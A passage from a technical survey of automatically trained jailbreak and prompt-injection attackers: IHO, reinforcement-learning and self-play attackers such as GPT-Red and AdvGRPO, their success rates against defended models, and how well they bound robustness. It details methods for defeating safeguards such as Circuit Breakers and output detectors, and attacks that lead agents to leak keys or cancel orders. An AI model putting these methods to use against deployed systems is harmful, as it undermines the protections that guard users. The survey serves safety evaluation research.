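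These figures come from a refusal-phrase judge. Paulus and colleagues rescored some of them with StrongREJECT, which uses a language model to rate from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. On held-out goals against Vicuna-7B, AdvPrompter's ten-attempt score fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same with ten attempts but not always with one, although Paulus and colleagues write that it did not change. With one attempt against Mistral-7B, another open model, AdvPrompter led GCG's shared suffix by 54.3% to 46.2% under the refusal-phrase judge but trailed it by 35.1% to 41.4% under StrongREJECT.

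### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

GCG and AdvPrompter optimise for an affirmative opening to the target model's answer, but the rest of the answer can still be harmless. Limbach and colleagues' Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) instead trains the generator on a judge's score for the whole answer.

The generator is LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model. It starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, used this property to generate attacks without any attack training. Their method, Inpainting, fixes a harmful answer and lets the model fill in a prompt that could have led to it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls this baseline "nearly free" but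 warns that the prompts may be unreliable for harmful topics that developers filtered out of the model's training data.

IHO starts from Inpainting and adds feedback from the target. It looks for the generator weights θ that maximise

(1/|B|) · Σ_(b in B) E[ h(b, y) ], with p drawn from A_θ(· | b) and y drawn from P_M(· | p).

B is the set of |B| training goals, and b is one of them. The generator samples a prompt p from the distribution A_θ(· | b), and the target M samples an answer y from P_M(· | p). The judge gives the answer a score h(b, y) from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. E is the average over prompts and answers, so the objective is the average score of a single attempt. Unlike a GCG prompt, which always contains the original request, the generator's prompt can omit it, because the judge compares the answer with the goal.

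Gradient descent cannot maximise this quantity directly because of the two token choices described above. IHO instead turns the scores into comparisons between prompts. With 60 training goals, one cycle runs as follows:

1. The generator writes 15,360 prompts of up to 32 tokens, about 256 per goal. The target answers each one and StrongREJECT scores the answers.
2. For each goal, the algorithm selects the top 3% or so of prompts by score, discards any below 0.35, and pairs each of the rest with one of the lowest-scoring prompts.
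3. Training makes the better prompt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, and stops when the average score of new samples no longer improves.

IHO repeats the cycle six times with the improved generator. If no prompt for a goal reaches 0.35, that goal contributes no pairs to that cycle, so the generator can learn about it only from other goals.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

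L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · ( log(π_θ(p⁺)/π_0(p⁺)) − log(π_θ(p⁻)/π_0(p⁻)) ) ) ].

Here p⁺ is the better prompt in a pair, p⁻ is the worse one, and E is the average over pairs. π_θ(p) is the probability of prompt p under the current generator, and π_0(p) is its probability under the original generator, whose weights stay frozen. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss discourages the generator from moving away from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes p⁺ ten times as likely and p⁻ a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a whole prompt, so IHO masks some of the prompt's tokens and adds up the log probabilities the model gives them.

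An attacker's average score can rise while its success rate falls. Limbach and colleagues also applied their training procedure to PAIR, an attacker that uses an ordinary chat model to write prompts. One target used Circuit Breakers, a defence that makes a model answer harmful prompts with empty or incoherent text. Against this target, the average score on the training goals rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but the success rate fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which more often drew somewhat harmful answers but seldom ones that scored above 0.8.

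### The comparison on eight targets

Limbach and colleagues used 60 of the 100 JailbreakBench goals for training and held out the other 40. They trained one generator per target and compared these generators with earlier attacks, allowing each method 512 target responses per goal. A goal counted as broken if at least one response scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, such as scrambling the letters within words or changing capitalization. Jailbreak-R1 is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent on training goals, then on held-out goals.

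| Target | GCG | AmpleGCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 / 80 | 8 / 7 | 68 / 65 | 45 / 57 | 85 / 78 | 57 / 53 | 88 / 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 / 82 | 23 / 25 | 83 / 85 | 50 / 60 | 92 / 88 | 68 / 68 | 87 / 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | n/a | 0 / 0 | 22 / 23 | 10 / 12 | 38 / 55 | 33 / 30 | 55 / 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 / 60 | 2 / 0 | 33 / 40 | 73 / 72 | 72 / 68 | 58 / 50 | 73 / 80 |
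| Circuit Breakers | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 12 | 5 / 12 | 13 / 17 | 32 / 25 | 62 / 72 |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | n/a | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 7 / 10 | 13 / 20 | 35 / 57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 | 17 / 23 | 55 / 45 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 17 | 0 / 0 | 42 / 45 | 12 / 23 | 57 / 53 |

The detector is a second model that reads prompts and answers and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. GCG does not apply to these targets because it has no gradient through the detector. The last two rows list models that their developers trained on attacks.

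Two trained generators, AmpleGCG and IHO, each had 512 attempts per goal against Circuit Breakers. AmpleGCG succeeded on none of the 40 held-out goals, and IHO succeeded on 72%. By the inequality in the first section, IHO's result shows that robustness on these goals is at most 28%. AmpleGCG's result gives an upper bound of 100%, which is correct but uninformative.

AmpleGCG succeeded on none of the held-out goals against either Circuit Breakers or the undefended Llama 3, so its failure against Circuit Breakers is not evidence that the defence works. GCG's success rate fell from 60% on Llama 3 to 0% on Circuit Breakers, so the defence did stop that attack, but the model remained vulnerable to others.

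The equal budget covers only the responses that the judge scored in the test. IHO had already sent about 92,000 prompts to each target during training, while Limbach and colleagues used the published versions of AmpleGCG and Jailbreak-R1 without retraining them for these targets. Some of the 72-point gap may therefore come from IHO's training on the target, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the generators' designs. IHO's 92,000 prompts per target are still fewer than the 256,000 queries that GCG's usual settings use on a single goal.

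IHO scored higher on the held-out goals than on the training goals for six of the eight targets. Limbach and colleagues attribute this partly to slightly easier held-out goals, since several other attacks also did better on them. Each of the 40 goals is worth 2.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

The choice of judge has a larger effect. IHO was trained on StrongREJECT's scores, so it may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. On held-out goals against Circuit Breakers, the success rates are 25% for Inpainting and 72% for IHO under StrongREJECT, but 50% and 60% under a separate judge from HarmBench. The benefit of training shrinks from 47 points to 10, although human labelling of a sample also favoured IHO. Lowering StrongREJECT's success threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises IHO's rate on this target to 100% and Inpainting's to 85%, while AmpleGCG's reaches only 5%.

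### Cost per attack

IHO needed far fewer attempts than the other attackers. Limbach and colleagues calculated how many attempts each attacker needs per goal to reach an expected success rate of 30%: 11 for IHO, 56 for GCG, 71 for Jailbreak-R1, 252 for Inpainting and 416 for PAIR. The number of attempts matters where a provider might notice repeated attacks and close the account.

Their estimate of the computation required is less convincing. They estimate that IHO needs 2.4 × 10^14 operations to reach the 30% level and that Jailbreak-R1 needs 1.6 × 10^16, about 68 times as many. The figure for Jailbreak-R1 multiplies the operations needed to write each prompt by 75 iterations. Inpainting uses 75 unmasking steps, but none of the settings that the paper lists for Jailbreak-R1 is 75. Without that factor, Jailbreak-R1 would need about 2.1 × 10^14 operations, slightly fewer than IHO. The estimates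 for both methods exclude training.

### Transfer to other targets

Limbach and colleagues also used held-out goals to test each generator on targets it had not trained against. Generators transferred well between models of similar robustness. One trained on a strongly defended model remained effective against other strongly defended models, which suggests that the defences share weaknesses. Generators trained on weakly defended models were ineffective against strongly defended ones. Those trained on strongly defended models also lost some effectiveness against weakly defended ones, apparently because they had adapted to defences that the weaker models lacked.

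The most realistic test used GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model available through an API with an undisclosed content filter. Limbach and colleagues first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research grant for such testing. With 128 attempts per goal on GLM-5.3-Flash, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of goals and Inpainting on 27.5%. An IHO generator trained against the API reached 85.0%, and one trained only on Qwen2.5-32B reached 92.5%.

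Surprisingly, the transferred generator did better. All four percentages are multiples of 2.5, which fits a test on 40 goals, and in that case the two IHO generators are only three goals apart. Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen gave harmful answers more often early in training, so the generator had more successful prompts to learn from. Paulus and colleagues similarly found that their generator did much better against Llama 2 when its training started on Vicuna. Training against the final target is therefore not always the best way to attack it, particularly when early attempts rarely succeed.

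## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker on the scores that its own prompts earn. The attacker writes a prompt x, the target answers with y, and a judge gives the answer a score r(x, y), called the reward. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to raise the average reward. No gradient has to pass through the choice of tokens, because

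∇E[r] = E[ (r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log p(x) ],

where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights. Prompts that score above the baseline become more likely, and prompts that score below it become less likely. The judge only has to return a number, so the method also works on targets that reveal nothing but text.

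### Why these attackers collapse

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write questions that make a chatbot reply offensively. The attacker and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier judged the replies. Before this training, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had converged on variants of a single hypothetical question.

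This narrowing, called mode collapse, follows from the objective. An attacker that always sends its single most successful prompt maximises the average reward, just as the image attacks of Dong and colleagues would collapse onto one change without their entropy bonus. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

L = (1 − α) · L_RL + α · KL(p ‖ p_0).

L_RL falls as the reward rises. The KL divergence measures how far the attacker's token probabilities differ from those of the starting model p_0. The attacker reached the 40% rate at α = 0.3. At α = 0.4 it succeeded less often, but its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries.

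The 40% is a share of the questions the attacker generated, not of a fixed set of goals. The best of those questions must work at least 40% of the time, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. The figure doesn't measure how many different failures the chatbot has.

Collapse matters most when an evaluator allows several attempts. Suppose attacker A has one tactic, which always works on the same 30 of 100 goals. Attacker B picks at random among three tactics for each attempt, and each tactic works on a different 20 goals. With one attempt, A succeeds on 30% of goals and B on an expected 20%, so a reward for single attempts favours A. With ten attempts, A is still at 30%, while B reaches an expected 59% and so gives a much tighter bound on robustness.

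### Rewards for variety

The attacker in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) earned extra reward when the prompts in a training batch differed from each other. Without this extra reward, it produced only a very narrow set of prompts, both in tests for toxic output and in tests for false statements.

Prompts can differ in topic and still use the same tactic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, therefore handled topics and tactics separately. A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging the target's answer. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, with the reward

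R = R_success × R_example × R_new × R_length.

R_success is the judge's score. R_example applies only to the first attempt and measures its similarity to a sample attack for that goal. R_new applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. R_length penalises long prompts, because padding is an easy way to make two prompts look different. The terms are multiplied together, so a successful copy of an earlier attempt earns little reward.

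To measure similarity, Beutel and colleagues turned each whole prompt p into an embedding φ(p). They then removed the part that reflects the topic:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P,

where the matrix P keeps only the directions in which the embeddings of the goals lie. What remains should reflect the tactic.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, the attackers made ten attempts at each of 654 held-out goals. In the table, "any unsafe answer" is judged by a general moderation classifier, and "assigned goal" by a question specific to each goal. A diversity of 0 means all attacks are identical.

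| Training reward | Any unsafe answer | Assigned goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Unsafe answers, plus a bonus for differing from earlier batches | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Assigned goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Assigned goals, five attempts in training | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| Assigned goals, five attempts, topic removed | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

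The attacker in the top row drew an unsafe answer 96% of the time, but its success rate on assigned goals was 0%. The other attackers did little better on assigned goals, because they too learned mainly to trigger the moderation classifier. The method worked better for prompt injections, where each goal's own question was the only measure of success. An untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 42% for one trained with five attempts.

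Another option is to change the training objective. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) uses a GFlowNet, a method that trains a generator to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward, so two prompts with equal reward should appear equally often. With GPT-2 as the target, this produced varied prompts and a high rate of toxic answers. Safety-trained targets rarely gave toxic answers, which left too little reward to learn from, so the attacker needed a further stage of ordinary fine-tuning. After that stage, its prompts remained varied at every level of toxicity, while ordinary reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus generally failed to produce prompts that were both varied and successful.

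### How GPT-Red trains

In self-play, an attacker trains against a defender that is also learning. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker trained this way, mainly for prompt injection. The attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

The threat model lets GPT-Red change one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a small set of unimportant files. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the content its attack will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes these queries return the defender's full record of actions and its token probabilities, which outside attackers seldom see. GPT-Red's success rate with that access puts an upper limit on the defender's robustness only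 against attackers who also have it.

One round of training runs as follows:

1. The algorithm samples an environment, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from a pool.
2. It chooses the insertion point and the attacker's goal, such as leaking a private key or deleting a directory.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits a final version.
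4. Automatic checks test whether the final attack stays within the threat model. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The algorithm inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It computes a separate reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The algorithm discards the trial queries in step 3, so GPT-Red's reward depends only on the attack it submits. GPT-Red and the defender are usually rewarded on different criteria. GPT-Red earns its reward when a valid attack achieves the goal, but the defender must both resist the attack and complete the user's task, so a defender that stopped working whenever it saw suspicious text would gain little.

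The attacker is trained against a pool of defenders to prevent collapse. In early experiments with a single defender, it often produced only a narrow class of attacks. When the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker can succeed more often by identifying which one it is facing. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. The evidence that the final GPT-Red varies its attacks within a single environment is weaker, because it comes from reading examples.

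Training the defender alongside the attacker also improves the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others, and it was more prone to collapse. In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender.

### What GPT-Red learns and what it searches for

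GPT-Red is only partly amortised. Through training, it has learned a repertoire of tactics and some skill at probing a defender. In one exercise it found a secret four-digit PIN by sending queries that each narrowed the range of possible values. But it still has to search for each attack, testing drafts on the target and revising them for each new goal.

The break-even formula from the first section assumes that training lowers the cost per goal. GPT-Red tends to query the defender more often than an untrained GPT-5.5 with the same tools. If its cost per goal is higher than the untrained model's, training never breaks even. Its advantage is a higher success rate at the same number of queries, so an evaluator needs to report the number of queries with the success rate.

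Wallace and colleagues also measured how much the search helps without attack training. They prompted a frozen model, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse requests, to attack a GPT-5-series defender. Its success rate was higher when it made a series of queries and could learn from each result than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. This experiment supports giving attackers access to the target, but it did not test GPT-Red.

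### GPT-Red's attack results

The main evaluation used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents by prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human attacks with ones written by models, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human success rate when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and being able to query the defender made it much more successful. GPT-Red had the same kind of access and the highest success rate, so its lead over GPT-5.5 reflects its training.

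GPT-Red did not train on the competition scenarios, but it may have trained against the defender, GPT-5.1, because its training used a range of past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. The competition also fixed the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that it does not try.

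Another test used ten held-out tasks in which the attacker had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs through the set, starting fresh each time. Within a run, they chose which task to attack next and carried over what they had learned from earlier tasks. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-Red has an advantage on hard tasks, but ten tasks and three runs per attacker are too few to estimate its size reliably.

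GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then achieved all three of its objectives on the real machine: cutting an item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI built GPT-Red and ran all of these tests itself, and has since used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

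### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested how far attack skill carries over to new kinds of goals. At NVIDIA, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the attacker. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request and wrote a rubric for judging the answers. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no readable attack.

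| Goals | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, judged by a language model with a rubric | 33.9% | 85.0% | 51.1 |
| Unfamiliar, judged by fixed detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 |

The fall from 85.0% to 29.4% overstates the loss of skill because the two scores come from different judges and the untrained model also scored lower on the unfamiliar goals. Both models scored zero on some of those goals because the written instructions no longer matched what the detector looked for. The gains over the untrained model are a better measure because each compares two models under the same judge. By that measure, most of the benefit of training did not carry over to the unfamiliar goals.

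Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. Padmakumar and colleagues had ranked the versions by success on familiar goals, which put the version that did worse on unfamiliar goals first. Success on some unfamiliar goals also peaked after one pass through the training data, but success on familiar goals peaked after three. Evaluators who want to use an attacker on new kinds of goals should therefore hold out whole categories of goals when choosing between versions.

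### One message or several

An attacker that converses with its target can adapt without a separate stage of trial queries. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained single-turn attackers, which send one message, and multi-turn attackers, which send up to five and read each reply. Their method, AdvGRPO, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each goal the attacker makes a group of attempts, and the advantage of attempt i is

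A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

This replaces r − b in the gradient formula. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. AdvGRPO reduces this problem by using graded scores and also rewarding prompts that pursue the goal coherently. In multi-turn training, each message gets its own score.

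The table gives success rates on the 200 standard goals of HarmBench, with GPT-4.1 as the target in both training and testing. The untrained attackers had the same instructions as the trained ones.

| Attacker | Messages | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 5 | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to 5 | 60.0% | 91.0% |

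Before training, the extra messages added 27 points for the larger model and 8 for the smaller one. After training, they added 11.5 points for the larger model and 15 for the smaller one, so the smaller model seems to have learned to use a conversation better. The multi-turn attackers also had up to five chances to get a harmful answer, so part of their lead could come from the extra chances rather than from reading the replies.

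SEMA, an earlier attacker, writes all its messages in advance without seeing any replies. Its 14B version scored lower than AdvGRPO on HarmBench (84.5% vs. 91.0%) but higher on AdvBench (92.5% vs. 90.0%), which supplied the training goals for both methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that reading the replies helps AdvGRPO on less familiar goals. The two methods also use different rewards, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reading replies.

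The larger multi-turn attacker transferred well to three models it had not trained against, with success rates of 82.0% to 88.5% on HarmBench. The single-turn version scored 61.0% to 68.5%. Removing a model's refusals was less effective than training it to attack, and several models modified this way scored between 11.5% and 55.0% against GPT-4.1.

Attackers can also find weaknesses by using their allotted attempts on many separate prompts. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) samples 1,000 to 10,000 prompts for each goal or category of harm and keeps those that work. Even without attack training, it succeeded on 83% of HarmBench goals against a Llama 3 model with the Circuit Breakers defence, compared with 2% for GCG. A trained version uses DPO, as IHO does, to favour prompts that scored well against one target. Hu and colleagues found that success, variety and resemblance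 to real users' prompts trade off against each other. They remove duplicates from the training data so that the most common tactic does not dominate.

### Narrowing during joint training

Bullwinkel and colleagues also alternated between training attackers and defenders. An untrained attacker soon fell behind, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they started with one that had already learned to attack. The attacker again came to rely on a few framings. Two methods for keeping its token choices varied did not solve the problem, since an attacker can phrase one tactic in many ways.

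Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much less varied attacks became during training in three runs, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. By the final check, the average embedding distance between eight attacks on the same goal had fallen by 37%, 39% and 37%. Attacks that put the request in a hypothetical or fictional frame grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

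Despite the loss of variety, the share of goals broken in eight attempts against the original, untrained Phi-4-mini rose from between 15% and 23% to 100% in every run. A narrow attacker can be enough against a weak target. The loss of variety would matter more against a target that resists the favoured tactic, but this test did not include one.

Some of the narrowing may be due to length, because the attacks grew longer, and long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the narrowing is smaller, between 28% and 32%. These measurements used only 26 goals. Tava also ended training after seeing interim results, which makes the estimates less certain. Without a run against a frozen defender, the experiment can't show whether joint training caused the narrowing.

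### Training and test-time work compared

The attackers covered so far differ widely in how they divide their work between training and test time. The table starts with attackers that have no attack training, and those near the end combine learned skill with feedback from the target.

| Attacker | What it learns in training | What it does for a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Nothing | Takes one or more gradient steps |
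| GCG, separate searches | Nothing | Searches for a suffix, using the target's gradients and loss |
| Best-of-N | Nothing | Tries random changes to the request |
| PAIR | No attack training | Has a chat model rewrite the prompt in response to the target's answers |
| Inpainting | No attack training | Samples prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer |
| GCG, shared suffix | One suffix that works on many goals | Appends the suffix |
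| FGSM with predicted gradients | An estimate of the target's gradient | Takes one step after a partial forward pass |
| Adversarial Transformation Networks, AdvGAN and GAP++ | How to alter an image to fool one classifier | Makes one pass |
| Generators by Dong and colleagues | A distribution of changes for each image | Draws one or more changes |
| Generator by Dunn and colleagues | How to draw whole images that fool one classifier | Makes one pass per image |
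| AmpleGCG | To imitate suffixes that a search found | Samples hundreds of suffixes |
| AdvPrompter | To imitate suffixes from searches that it guided | Samples one or more suffixes |
| IHO | Which prompts draw harmful answers from one target | Samples prompts |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Which prompts earn a high reward | Samples prompts |
| Attacker by Perez and colleagues | Which questions draw offensive replies | Samples questions |
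| Jailbreak-Zero, trained version | Which prompts score well against one target | Samples thousands of prompts and keeps those that work |
| Attacker by Padmakumar and colleagues | How to turn a stated goal and disguise into an attack | Writes one attack for each set of instructions |
| AdvGRPO, single-turn, and the attacker by Tava | Which single messages succeed | Writes one message per attempt |
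| SEMA | How to plan a whole conversation | Writes all messages in advance |
| Attacker by Beutel and colleagues | How to reach a goal in ways not yet tried | Writes a series of attacks, given the results of earlier ones |
| AdvGRPO, multi-turn | How to continue after each reply | Sends up to five messages and reads the replies |
| GPT-Red | Tactics and how to probe a defender | Tests and revises drafts on the target, then submits one attack |

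## Why a generator's success rate falls short of the worst case

A trained generator usually breaks fewer goals than an attacker with unlimited skill and time could, so its attack success rate is below the worst-case failure rate V. The difference has four sources: attacks that no known method finds, the limits of using one set of weights for every goal, incomplete training, and goals or targets unlike those in training. An evaluator who can tell these sources apart knows whether to build a larger generator, train it for longer, collect more varied goals, or go back to searching for attacks one goal at a time.

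### Splitting the shortfall

Let P be the success rate of the best known per-input optimisation, which runs a fresh search on each goal. Let G be the highest rate that a generator of a given size could reach with ideal weights. The trained generator succeeds at rate T on its training goals and at rate A on held-out goals. If the two sets of goals are equally difficult, then

V − A = (V − P) + (P − G) + (G − T) + (T − A).

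In an invented example, V is 62%, P is 54%, G is 46%, T is 43% and A is 40%. The 22-point shortfall splits as follows.

| Part | Size in points | Cause | Can an evaluator measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V − P | 8 | The best known search misses some attacks | No, except on very small networks |
| P − G | 8 | No single set of weights produces a working attack for every goal | Only indirectly, by training larger generators |
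| G − T | 3 | Training did not reach the best weights | Only indirectly, by training longer or starting again |
| T − A | 3 | The generator does worse on goals it has not seen | Yes, if the two sets of goals are equally difficult |

The generator's 40% shows that robustness is at most 60%. The search lowers that limit to 46%, and the true robustness is 38%.

Nobody can measure V − P for a large model, because P is already the success rate of the best known attack. If a new attack broke three more goals in every hundred, P would rise to 57% and V − P would shrink to 5 points, but the evaluator could not know that 5 points remained.

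P − A is easier to measure because the evaluator only has to run the search and the generator on the same held-out goals. In the example, it is 14 points. This difference is the amortisation gap on new goals, meaning the success lost by using one trained generator instead of the best attack for each goal.

Dividing those 14 points further takes more tests. If a larger generator does better, size was probably part of the problem, but if it does no better, its training may have got stuck. Comparing T with A can also mislead if one set of goals is harder than the other, and IHO's higher scores on held-out goals suggest that the sets can differ in this way. To correct for this, the evaluator can run the same search on both sets and check whether the generator trails the search by more on held-out goals than on training goals.

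Detecting a small difference between success rates requires many goals. With 100 goals, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a 3-point difference between two sets of 100 goals could easily be chance. Each set would need about 4,800 goals to reduce the standard error of the difference to one point. Comparing two attackers on the same goals usually requires fewer, since both face the same difficult goals.

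A generator's success rate also falls when it attacks a model it wasn't trained against, and this loss can be much larger than any in the example. Baluja and Fischer's MNIST generator lost most of its success on a classifier that differed only in its starting weights. New kinds of goals can cause as large a loss. Padmakumar and colleagues' general-purpose attacker kept only a small part of its gain from training when its goals were of a kind it hadn't trained on.

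### The amortisation gap in variational inference

The term "amortisation gap" comes from variational inference, a way of fitting models with hidden variables. A variational autoencoder describes each image x by a short list of hidden numbers, and it needs a probability distribution over the lists that could have produced x. The exact distribution takes too much computation to find. Optimising separately for each image can give q*, the best approximation within a simple family such as independent normal distributions. The usual method instead trains a network, called the encoder, to output an approximation q in one pass.

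Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much each shortcut costs. The quality of an approximation is a score L[q] that can never exceed log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the image. The total loss is therefore

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap, caused by the simple family, and the second is the amortisation gap, caused by the encoder. These were the results on training images with independent normal distributions, in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

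| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The encoder's share of the loss grew from about half on digits to almost three quarters on CIFAR-10. If attack generators behave similarly, their amortisation gap should matter most on varied and difficult goals.

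A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But on held-out images, a larger encoder overfitted and did worse than a smaller one with a more flexible family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) describes the same trade-off, in which an encoder with too little capacity widens the gap and one with too much generalises poorly. By analogy, enlarging an attack generator may reduce P − G while increasing T − A.

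*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) measures how far the encoder falls short on new images by optimising afresh for each test image and comparing the result with the encoder's. In a model of handwritten digits, most of the overfitting came from the encoder. An evaluator can do the equivalent test for an attack generator by running a search on held-out goals.

The analogy fails when it comes to estimating V, the counterpart of log p(x). Cremer and colleagues could estimate log p(x) with slow sampling methods, and on simulated digits and clothing their lower estimates came within 0.1 nat of an upper bound. No comparable method estimates V from above for a large model under attack, so V − P, the counterpart of the approximation gap, is unknown.

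### When a generator beats a search

A perfect search run separately on each goal would do at least as well as a generator shared across goals. Real searches stop early, get stuck, or minimise a loss that only roughly tracks success, so a generator can beat them, as AmpleGCG did on goals where its teacher had failed. Training on many goals helps the generator because a tactic learned on an easy goal may also work on a hard one, where a search starting from scratch gets little useful feedback. If P − A is −5 points, the search missed attacks it could have found, since sharing weights doesn't make new attacks possible.

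For the same reason, combining attackers gives the tightest bound, even when one has a lower success rate. If the target answers at random, both attackers' attempts count toward the total. For example, a search with 400 attempts per goal and a generator with 100 together give a lower bound on V_500, the worst-case failure rate with 500 attempts.

The evaluator can run the generator on every goal, then run the search only on the goals that the generator failed to break. Amos notes that a standard solver can redo the cases that an amortised model solved badly, provided there is a quick way to check the model's solutions. In an attack evaluation, the judge provides this check. Suppose the search could break 54 of 100 goals and the generator breaks 40, including 6 that the search would miss. The search then runs on the remaining 60 goals and breaks 20 of them. Together the two attackers break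 60 goals, the same number as if both had run on all 100, with 40% less searching.

Amos also distinguishes fully amortised models, which predict a solution without evaluating the objective, from semi-amortised models, which evaluate it while producing the solution, usually over several steps. AdvGAN is fully amortised, and GPT-Red is closer to semi-amortised.

### Gradient masking

Searches on image classifiers often fail because the target gives them useless gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 100, for example, leaves every predicted label the same, so V does not change. But the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, is roughly proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to wrong labels. If the output for the correct label originally exceeds the next highest by 5, the multiplication reduces that probability from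 about e^(−5), or 0.7%, to about e^(−500), which a computer at ordinary precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so its success rate falls sharply and the classifier looks robust, although it fails on the same inputs as before.

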